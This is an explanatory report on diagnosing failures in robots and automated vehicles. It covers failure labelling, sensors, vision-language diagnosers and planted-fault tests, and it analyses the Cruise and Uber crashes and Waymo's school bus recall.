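To test the labels, three reviewers separately classified 30 failures into these three groups. All three agreed on 26 (kappa 0.86). In another sample of 30, with 11 finer categories, they agreed on 24 (kappa 0.79). That is good agreement, but reviewers who watch the same recording can all make the same mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that agreement on a set of failure labels for software agents showed that the labels were reproducible, but not that they named the correct causes.

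Wang and colleagues have some better evidence that their diagnosis was useful. They added planning guidance, a visual memory and position corrections to address the three groups of failures, and the success rate rose from 19% to 47%. But these additions might have helped regardless of how the failures were labeled, so the improvement doesn't confirm that any particular failure was labeled correctly.

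Automated tools can label failures accurately when there are few labels to choose from. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a program that separated grasping failures from planning failures on a real robot. It was right in 49 of 51 clear cases, or 49 of all 58 failures if the unclear ones count as errors. However, a bad camera calibration could cause either kind of failure.

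Two other approaches get a little closer to a cause by checking what information the system had. *RoboQuest* (2026) describes a log of the camera views the model received at each decision. An unnoticed error counts as a wrong decision if the views contained the evidence the model needed, and as missing evidence if they did not. The system in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) lists the facts it has gathered about a room before it makes a plan. It failed 5.5% of its tasks in one household simulator, and a wrong or incomplete list accounted for 4.5 of those percentage points. An investigator can read the list and find, for example, that a fork is missing. But neither approach establishes whether the network overlooked the fork or a program damaged the picture.

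### Which sensors reveal the cause

A diagnosis can also go wrong because the tool has the wrong sensors. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a two-armed robot that turns a key with one hand and pushes a door with the other. The door opens only if the push is strong enough while the key is turned. The required force is hidden and changes with every attempt. A scripted controller made 758 attempts, many with a deliberate fault, and the team determined each failure's cause from the recorded motion and forces.

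They then trained the same simple classifier on one kind of sensor data at a time to tell late-hand failures from weak-push failures. Each score below is the chance that the classifier ranks a random late-hand failure above a random weak-push failure on the same door, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Key hand late | Pushing hand late |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist torque of the key hand | 1.00 | 0.75 |
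| Wrist force of the pushing hand | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Joint positions and speeds of both arms | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Three cameras | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A tool with only the pushing hand's force sensor would misclassify a late key hand as a weak push and recommend pushing harder. The joint readings of both arms were enough to avoid this error, and they take far less storage and processing than video. But the result depends on the controller's fixed schedule. When the arms started at random times, a tool could not reliably identify the late hand from either the joint readings or the cameras.

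Some causes did not show up in any sensor data. If the key hand was late, the push came before the key had turned, so the recording could not show whether the push would also have been too weak. Bonin and colleagues replayed 386 failures with corrections to test how useful a diagnosis is. Naming one cause and correcting only that, with a second try if needed, repaired 211. A more cautious method checked only whether the two hands had acted together, tried the matching correction, and applied both corrections if that failed. It repaired 297, as many as a method given the true causes. A tool that can leave the cause undecided may therefore be more useful than one that always names a single cause.

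### Why a convincing account from video can be wrong

Several failure diagnosers are vision-language models, which take pictures and a question and answer in words. They can produce a fluent explanation even when the pictures don't show the cause. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. These causes look much alike on camera. The paper's best image classifier identified the cause about 55% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common cause. A classifier using force and gripper readings was right 98.6% of the time.

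Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that part of this contrast comes from the design, because their simulator doesn't draw grip force, weight or friction. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy object.

They also gave eight pictures from each failure to six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. For dropped objects, none of the models did better than always guessing the most common cause. Even when the cause was visible, such as something hiding the object, no model was right more than 42% of the time, while a simple classifier was right 91% of the time. Stronger models than these small ones may interpret the pictures better, but they can't identify a cause that the pictures don't show.

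The models' "cannot be determined" answers and stated confidence were also unreliable. One model gave that answer for every dropped object when the option came last in the list, but for only 3% to 6% when it came first. Another reported 100 out of 100 confidence every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When Pathak and Krishna supplied the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models were right 46% to 54% of the time, which was better than always guessing the most common answer.

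High scores can also be misleading. One of Pathak and Krishna's image classifiers identified the causes of placement failures 99.8% of the time, but only 60.5% from new camera angles. One of the causes involved moving a container, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture.

A model's answer may not reflect the information it holds internally. Bonin and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, whether a particular hand had been late. The answers ranged from worse than guessing to nearly perfect, depending on the question's wording, but a simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers scored 0.98 or better for either hand. Careful reasoning in the answer doesn't fully prevent errors. The human study in *Guardian* (2025), which describes a vision-language failure detector, checks whether the final answer follows from the written reasoning,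 but an answer can follow from a wrong description of the picture.

### Tests with planted faults

Most benchmarks for failure diagnosis contain no planted code defects, probably because researchers build them to compare or improve policies and treat the surrounding code as correct. Researchers also need to know the cause of every failure, which is easy in a simulator when the cause is a heavy object or a missed grasp. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classifies about 75% of 180 failures as task-level problems, such as missed grasps, and 25% as model-level problems, such as misjudged depth. It has no category for code defects, so a stale calibration file would probably have counted as misjudged depth. Picture-based question sets, such as the one in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025),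 are also poorly suited to defects that only the code or the logs would reveal.

Some researchers do plant suitable faults, but they measure how well a robot copes and do not require a tool to name the fault. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) describes tests in which the wrist camera is out of place or every commanded motion is rotated by 2 to 25 degrees, much as a bad calibration file would. *BT-Agent* (2026) describes out-of-date position estimates and actions that report success without finishing. ROCAS and the method for estimating the effect of fog or blur do look for causes, but ROCAS searches settings and the other method searches visual conditions.

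A tool that can read the code has a better chance of finding a defect in it. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a language model that had access to a robot's camera images and control program. The robot kept placing objects 5 to 8 cm off target. The model classed the error as too large for a tuning problem and traced it to the formula that converts a point in the image into a position in space. This is only one example, and the robot's controller was ordinary code.

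In *RoboDx*, the closest test of diagnosis with planted faults, Dan (2026) put defects in the navigation code of a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one part of the test, an AI model can't see the code and has to choose the cause from a list, using a limited budget of measurements, such as a drive along a straight line. Dan analyzed 44 tasks with one defect and 50 with two.

| Method | Right with one defect (of 44) | Right with two defects (of 50) |
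|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, choosing its own measurements | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, choosing its own measurements | 34 | 2 |
| A program that measures at random and compares the results with a simulation of every listed cause | 22 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given well-chosen measurements and a simulation of every listed cause | 44 | 50 |

In one task, the robot steered too weakly and lacked a speed cap. Opus measured a top speed of 0.6 m/s, the rated limit, and concluded that the cap was probably in place. This was plausible, but another line of code also limited the speed, so the measurement would have been the same with or without the cap.

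The models mostly lacked accurate predictions of what each cause would do. Opus had gathered enough measurements to identify the cause in 46 of the 52 tasks it got wrong. Having the models write their own predictions didn't detectably help, but with the simulator's predictions, all four models that Dan tested got at least 89 of the 94 tasks right. The models did poorly on tasks with two defects, which may be partly because the instructions didn't include that possibility.

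When Opus could read and edit the code, its repairs passed every hidden test on 49 of the 50 two-defect tasks, but only 17 of those repairs removed both defects. Many of the remaining defects were settings whose correct values weren't in the documentation, so Opus may have had no way to know they were wrong.

Dan's robot has no learned policy. Faults in the robot's body, such as undersized wheels, appear in the list only as wrong answers, so a tool that always blamed the code would never be wrong to do so. A tool that always blamed the policy would do just as well on most benchmarks for learned robots. Outside robotics, *VERSE* (2026) reports planting one fault in each of 1,354 recorded runs of software agents. In 62.0% of the runs, an automated supervisor's first choice was the affected part of the software around the model. This test didn't include faults in the model's training either.

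Researchers could test both kinds of fault in simulation with the arm that reaches for a moved cup:

| | Training included moved cups | Training had no moved cups |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer works | Success | Generalization failure |
| Buffer delivers old pictures | Code defect | Both |

The failures would have to look alike on video. Otherwise, a tool could learn the appearance of each setup, as the placement classifier did. The researchers could confirm the correct causes by repairing the buffer and retraining the policy, separately and together. In the version with both problems, a tool would have to name both.

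## Can a crash happen when no software has malfunctioned?

Yes, a crash can happen without a software malfunction if "malfunction" means a part or program failing to do what its developers specified. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, finished a root cause analysis that December. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy with California's utilities regulator. Exponent found no evidence of "hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed", but it described errors in tracking the pedestrian, in classifying the collision and in the map.

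### The Cruise crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right lane. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and its driver fled.

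The table below condenses a timeline from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which merged the timing data from several charts and tables in Exponent's report. Time zero is the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 s | The automated driving system (ADS) predicts that she will cross its lane | rising |
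| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 s | Her predicted path and the Nissan's become consistent with a collision | rising |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 s | The ADS loses track of her and recognizes her only intermittently from then on | about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
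| −0.25 s | The ADS commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her, and the ADS registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | falling |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop | falling |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good | 0 |

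The prediction at −7.7 seconds came from a deep learning model. According to Koopman, it predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived, so the car gained about 8 mph while she was still in front of it. She did clear the lane, as predicted. But Koopman argues that the car may have broken California law by accelerating, because the law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed for her safety.

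The model also did reasonably well at −4.8 seconds, when its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan pointed to a collision. But the ADS only checked whether either path would cross its own. It didn't account for the possibility that the two might hit each other, or for where she might go if they did. Exponent counts this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

After the Nissan hit her, the ADS could no longer track her reliably. It braked because it detected something in the space ahead, but a quarter of a second of braking reduced its speed by only 0.5 mph.

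The side-impact error followed from the lost track. The ADS works out where a collision has happened from the tracked object's position just before impact. By then the lidar sensors could detect little of the woman except one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The ADS therefore placed her beside the car, although she was in front of it.

The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. For a side impact, its rules required the less drastic response of pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabeled on the map, so the ADS didn't classify the spot as a valid place to stop and started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

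Luu, in notes on a law firm's review of Cruise's response to the crash, writes that the car could have moved as much as 100 feet. It stopped dragging the woman early because one wheel was spinning on her leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor. An investigator who had only the fault log might have blamed the crash on a broken wheel sensor.

### What "no software faults" leaves out

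Exponent checked whether the car already had a fault before the crash. The car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration that morning, but technicians cleaned the sensors, and calibration tests showed that they had resolved the problem. The other maintenance records showed no persistent fault that could explain the crash, and the car was not running in a degraded state beforehand.

However, the finding covers only "reported" failures and faults. A program that passes on a wrong but plausible number may not report a fault, as with the mixed units and stale frames that can make a good policy look badly trained. Exponent relied on documents, interviews with Cruise's staff and a frame-by-frame review of the recorded data, and it acknowledges that it didn't have time to evaluate every aspect of the software's design and performance. Its work makes a hardware failure or a crashed program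 unlikely, but Exponent could have missed a subtle coding error.

The map undermines the claim more directly. A mislabeled lane edge is a wrong value in a data file, much like the stale calibration file in the cup example, so if that file was a code defect, the mislabeled edge was too. The crash involved "no software faults" only if the map doesn't count as software.

Exponent names the side-impact error as the root cause of the dragging and the map error as a contributing factor. The counterfactual test doesn't clearly support that ranking. If the ADS had registered a frontal impact, the car would have stayed where it was. It would probably also have stayed if the map had been right, because the ADS would have found that the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise redacted the criteria for an acceptable stopping place, so outsiders can't check whether some other condition would have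 made the car move.

Still, there is a practical reason to put the side-impact error first. A correct map would have helped only because the car happened to be in the outermost lane already. If the car had been one lane further left, the same side-impact error would have made it try to pull over with a person underneath it, even with a perfect map.

Exponent applies the counterfactual test more convincingly to another possible cause of the dragging. The ADS kept losing its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but the collision rules treat everything that isn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user. If the ADS had recognized her as a pedestrian and still put her in the wrong place, the car would have pulled over anyway.

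### Koopman's rereading

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly accepts Exponent's facts but draws different lessons from them. He argues that if nothing broke, the crash shows why engineers have to look for functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. His examples include a car that in effect lost track of a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away, and a design that let the car move again without waiting for remote assistance. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Making it wait briefly would not have required better sensors or a better neural network.

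He also disputes whether the first impact was unavoidable. Exponent concludes that it "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But Exponent also calculates that the car could have avoided her completely by requesting braking 0.78 seconds before contact. Koopman points out that it was therefore physically possible for the car to stop in time.

He is right, but she landed in the lane at that same moment, 0.78 seconds before contact. A car that waited for her to enter its lane would have had no time to recognize her before it needed to brake. A better argument starts from the Nissan's collision, which came 2.1 seconds before that deadline, when the Cruise car was about 75 feet from where it would hit her. By Exponent's figures, braking hard at any point in those 2.1 seconds would have been enough. That is difficult to reconcile with the firm's conclusion,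 unless the redacted passages give a reason.

Exponent also compares the car with a human driver. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. That adds up to at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard it holds the car to. He says Exponent treats it as acceptable for the car to accelerate confidently toward a pedestrian, then excuses it for reacting no faster than a person, then treats it as an immature machine that couldn't have recognized what was underneath it. His criticism is a little harsh, since Exponent also says that an attentive human would have investigated before driving on after the impact. But he has a point about the braking, because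 whether a person would also have hit her matters for blame but doesn't show engineers whether the software had a weakness they could fix.

One of his corrections is less convincing. He writes that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's hood before it ran over her, while Exponent says she was face down on the road. The claim about the hood comes from notes of what a remote assistance worker said, and the law firm was unable to interview that worker. Exponent, which had the car's video, says the hood she was on was the Nissan's.

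### Which links were learned?

The table sorts each link by the kind of component it depended on, as far as the published text allows.

| Link in the chain | Kind of component | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that she would clear the lane | Learned | How the ADS used the prediction to choose its speed |
| Not considering a collision between her and the Nissan | Cannot be sorted | Most of the description of the planner |
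| Losing track of her | Cannot be sorted | Whether a learned classifier, a hand-written tracking program or both failed |
| Lidar that could see only a leg | Sensor coverage | Little that matters here |
| Registering a side impact | Probably a hand-written rule working from a wrong position | How the ADS calculated the location |
| Choosing to pull over after a side impact | Hand-written rule | The full list of conditions and responses |
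| Rejecting the outermost lane as a place to stop | Map data | How the wrong label got into the map |
| Not recognizing her legs under the car | Cannot be sorted | How the ADS processed the camera's pictures after the impact |
| Stopping because the wheels disagreed | Probably a hand-written rule | The exact thresholds |

Only the first link is clearly learned, and its prediction was correct. Learned components could still be at fault, because the lost track came near the start of the failure and perception systems usually depend on neural networks. Cruise blacked out nearly all of Exponent's account of how perception worked, most of its account of how the ADS interpreted the two collisions, and two section titles.

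This crash shows how problems with sensor coverage and perception can be confused. The lidar's poor view helps explain the error at the moment of impact, but a wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The ADS briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. More sensors would not have solved that, because the information was already in the images.

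### How Cruise could recall software that had no coding error

On November 2, 2023, Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, that it was recalling the collision detection software in its driverless cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. It describes the defect only as a behavior, in which the car may try to pull over after some collisions when it should stay put. The official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), lists "NR", for "not reported", under "Description of the Cause".

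The legal meaning of "defect" is much broader than a coding error. The U.S. Code defines it to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". NHTSA (2016) adds, in guidance on automated vehicles, that this covers design defects and that software and the data it uses count as vehicle equipment. On that reading, a mislabeled map could be a defect. The recall reports don't mention the map, although Cruise's public summary of the Exponent findings does.

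According to NHTSA, there are two ways to establish a defect:

- If nobody knows why a part fails, its record can be enough. A US appeals court ruled in a 1975 case about General Motors wheels that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, and that regulators don't have to find an engineering explanation.
- If the cause is known, regulators don't have to count failures. Software can be defective before it has ever failed on the road.

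The defect must also create an unreasonable risk to safety, which is judged by the harm expected in the future. If the hazard is serious enough, even a very small number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable.

The second route suits the Cruise case much better. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Luu notes that Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles before their first pedestrian injury. At those rates, the expected number of such collisions in 5 million miles is between 0.05 and 0.5, so there was a 61% to 95% chance that the driving record would have contained none for a regulator to act on.

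The wording of a recall is therefore poor evidence about what went wrong in the software. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023), a letter acknowledging an earlier Cruise recall, uses the word "error" in its heading. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation that followed the October crash, refers to "a defect in its ADS software". A reader could easily take both to mean a bug, but the law doesn't require one in either case.

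The recall also dealt with only part of the problem. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It identified five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and noted that the Cruise car had tried to avoid the collision each time. It closed the case because the recall addressed what the cars did after a collision and Cruise had gone out of business. Koopman's complaint about accelerating toward a person in a crosswalk therefore has no official answer.

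### The Uber crash in Tempe

The published record is much clearer about how code and perception interacted in an earlier crash. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

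The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the ADS couldn't settle on what she was.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
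| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The changing labels did so much harm because the ADS had a rule that whenever an object's label changed, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Suppose the ADS located her 10, 14 and 18 feet from the median at one-second intervals. Together, those positions show somebody crossing the road at 4 feet per second. If her label changed each time, the software would have only the latest position and no sign that she was moving.

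A second rule made the ADS's predictions worse when it kept the same label for an object. The ADS gave each type of object a likely goal, and for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. So as a woman walked across the road, the ADS alternated between predicting that she would stand still and predicting that she would travel parallel to the SUV.

It is nearly right to say, as people sometimes do, that the crash happened because Uber's software couldn't handle jaywalkers. The ADS didn't assign a crossing goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. The NTSB says that if the ADS had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but it never classified her as one.

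The ADS recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and a third rule took effect. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or changing the braking more abruptly than its limit allowed, the ADS suppressed braking for one second. The delay gave the ADS time to check that the hazard was real and the safety operator time to take over, though no alarm sounded to alert her. When the delay ended, the ADS could no longer avoid a collision within those limits. It sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown, because its design didn't allow maximum braking just to soften an impact. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

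Removing the delay alone might not have saved her. The ADS could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², but had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately under that limit would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. With the full 7 m/s² available at once, it would have been about 18 mph. An investigator who tested only the delay would therefore have underestimated the combined effect of the braking rules.

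The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator rather than to a bug or a learned error. It found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever its automated driving system was in control, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the SUV to less than 10 mph in the other three.

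### Is "bug or learned error" a question with one answer?

In Tempe, the unstable labels probably came from a learned classifier. The NTSB doesn't explain how the classifier worked, but it says this kind of development relies on machine learning. The rules that ignored past positions and delayed braking were ordinary code. Because they did what Uber's engineers had designed them to do, they were functional insufficiencies rather than code defects, however bad the design was.

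Coded and learned components also can't be judged separately. Uber introduced the braking delay, a coded rule, because it was worried that unreliable perception would cause false alarms. The delay would have been unnecessary if perception had been perfect, but since it wasn't, removing the delay might have led to dangerous emergency stops.

A steadier classifier might not have prevented the crash either, because a steady but wrong label could have led to the same result. At 3.9 seconds, the ADS had labeled her a "vehicle" for long enough to use some of her earlier positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. Keeping her earlier positions through every change of label would have given the ADS better evidence that she was crossing, though the rule about goals might have outweighed that evidence.

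For the Cruise crash, the question has at least two answers because there were two failures. In the first impact, the planner didn't anticipate the Nissan's collision, and the perception system lost track of the woman afterward. The dragging involved a wrong position, a rule that acted on it, and a wrong label in the map. The wrong label is the closest thing to an ordinary bug in either crash. The lost track is the most likely learned error, but the redactions make that impossible to confirm.

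Testing each component separately could easily have missed both problems. Cruise's collision rules might work perfectly when given the pedestrian's accurate position. Scoring a classifier one picture at a time penalizes switching between two wrong labels no more than repeating one of them, but in Uber's software every switch erased the evidence that the woman was moving.

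## Does a software fix prove the diagnosis?

A successful fix is evidence for a diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because a change can stop a failure without removing its cause. Failures that continue after a fix don't disprove the diagnosis either, since they may have a different cause. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, changed its software in November 2025 to keep its cars from passing school buses that had stopped for children. A year later, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the change.

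### Waymo's diagnosis

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its flashing red lights and stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. The first investigation began with a car in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students getting off.

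In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that Waymo submitted:

1. The automated driving system (ADS) already had a feature meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.
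3. After that, the ADS sometimes concluded, while yielding to a school bus, that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The feature then made the car move on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This could explain the Atlanta case, since a car waiting beside the front corner of a bus might well register as in the bus's way. Waymo's first known event also dates from September 22, but the form gives no location and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, so it may be a different event.

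Waymo's engineers identified the behavior in October while analyzing a rise in the rate at which cars passed extended stop arms. On October 30, a company committee decided to send a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and all affected vehicles received it between November 5 and 17. Waymo tied the behavior to 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14 and reported no collisions.

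The diagnosis, like the result of a release search, rests partly on timing. The feature predated the new prediction method, and Waymo says the behavior appeared only with the new release. But the release reached most cars within weeks of the start of the school year, when encounters with school buses would have risen anyway.

If the release created the problem, Waymo's earlier safety record could not have revealed it. NHTSA notes that the company's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but they drove those miles with older software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman makes this point about any new failure, noting that safe miles under one version didn't predict how the next would behave around school buses.

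### What the fix changed

Waymo says the fix changed the ADS's priorities so that it no longer puts getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo doesn't mention reversing the change to the prediction method, though by its account that should also have worked, because the failure required both the new predictions and the old priorities. An advantage of changing the priorities is that the car should stay stopped even if a later release again classifies it as blocking a bus.

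The fix therefore doesn't show whether the failure began in a learned component. Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was a neural network, hand-written code or a mixture, and the form's "Description of the cause" field is blank. The failure may have started as a generalization failure, with a network wrongly predicting that a loading bus was about to pull away, or as a code defect in the new method. Changing the priorities would have stopped the car from moving in either case.

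The predictions may even have been right. The driver of a bus that is loading children does intend to drive on, usually within a minute or so. A more accurate method might have predicted this sooner and triggered a feature whose designers hadn't allowed for the law on school buses. In that case every component worked as designed, and the failure was a functional insufficiency.

Koopman writes that he would expect end-to-end machine learning to have trouble with rare situations and unusual rules, though he doesn't claim that it caused these incidents. Waymo describes a distinct feature and a distinct prediction method, which suggests that its system has at least some separate parts.

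The November release also contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, which Waymo doesn't describe. Because several things changed together, the release alone could not have shown that the change in priorities was responsible, even if no Waymo car had ever passed a stopped school bus again.

A better test would be to rebuild each of the 12 cited events in a simulator from the recorded data, confirm that the old software still drives past the bus, and then change only the priorities. If the car remained stopped every time, the diagnosis would be well supported for those 12 events. Waymo reports "successful validation" of the fix but doesn't describe the validation.

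### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus passing violations by Waymo taxis by November 20, 2025. Five came after Waymo's November 5 letter to the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout lasted until November 17 and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

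An event on December 1 is harder to dismiss because every car had the fix by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes the district as saying that a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. The district's account doesn't make clear whether the car stopped first. Waymo's diagnosis covers only cars that had stopped or were stopping, so a car that drove past without slowing would have had a different problem.

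Investigators have published much more about an event on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on an Austin street, in clear daylight. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

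This sequence differs from the one in the recall. The NTSB's account doesn't indicate that the ADS treated the car as blocking another vehicle. The car waited until the agent gave a wrong answer, and it would presumably have kept waiting if the agent had answered "Yes". The NTSB hasn't published what the agent could see, so the agent may have answered carelessly or may have had a poor or delayed picture. It is also unclear why the ADS needed an answer. It may have been unable to determine whether the lights were on, or Waymo may have required a person to confirm before the car moved.

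In footage from a bus's side camera, the January event would look much like the ones behind the recall, in which a car slows or stops for the bus and then drives on too early. Telling them apart requires the ADS's internal record and the remote assistance messages. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, one of them right behind the Waymo. Their behavior may help in judging how serious the violation was, but it doesn't help explain why the Waymo moved.

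The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23 and released these preliminary findings on March 3. It is also looking into the other Austin incidents, including one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. It hasn't yet determined a probable cause. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) described the investigation as still under way in November. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

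NHTSA closed its first investigation and on November 6, 2026, opened a recall query (RQ26006), an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), based on NHTSA's opening document, reports that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the first investigation happened after November 17, 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the incidents. Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

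The published counts don't reliably show how many incidents there were. NHTSA lists eight citations from the Austin district but treats the total as confidential. A Reuters report in Claims Journal gives 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta. But the Austin count had already reached 19 in November 2025, so that figure can't include the events of December and January. Education Week (2026) put the Austin total at 23 by the time the NTSB got involved, and School Transportation News reported 24 in January.

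### Why a count needs a denominator

The fix could have made violations less frequent even if most incidents came after it. Waymo's first known event came eight weeks before the rollout ended, and NHTSA's query opened almost a year after it ended. Because the cars had more time on the road after the fix, they could have committed more violations in total but fewer per school bus they met.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped school buses before the fix and passed 12 of them illegally. After the fix they met 2,000 and passed 6. The count halved, but the rate fell by three-quarters:

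- Before: 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%
- After: 6 / 2,000 = 0.3%

A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the fix had no effect, each of the 18 violations would have had a one-in-three chance of falling in the earlier period, since a third of the encounters happened then. The probability of 12 or more falling in that period would be about 0.4%.

Now suppose that the cars met 3,000 buses after the fix and passed 18. Then 18 of the 30 violations, a majority, came after the fix, yet the rate halved from 1.2% to 0.6%. NHTSA's statement could be true whether the rate fell like this, stayed the same, or rose. We can't tell which happened without the number of encounters in each period, which Waymo and NHTSA haven't published.

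Miles driven are a poor substitute for the number of school buses the cars meet. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, but a car can drive all night without meeting a school bus. If the fleet added miles in cities or at hours with few school buses, failures per mile would fall even if the cars still failed at every bus they met.

The numerator, the number of recorded violations, is unreliable too. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta someone has to witness the violation. If Atlanta put cameras on its buses, the number of recorded violations would probably rise even if the software stayed the same.

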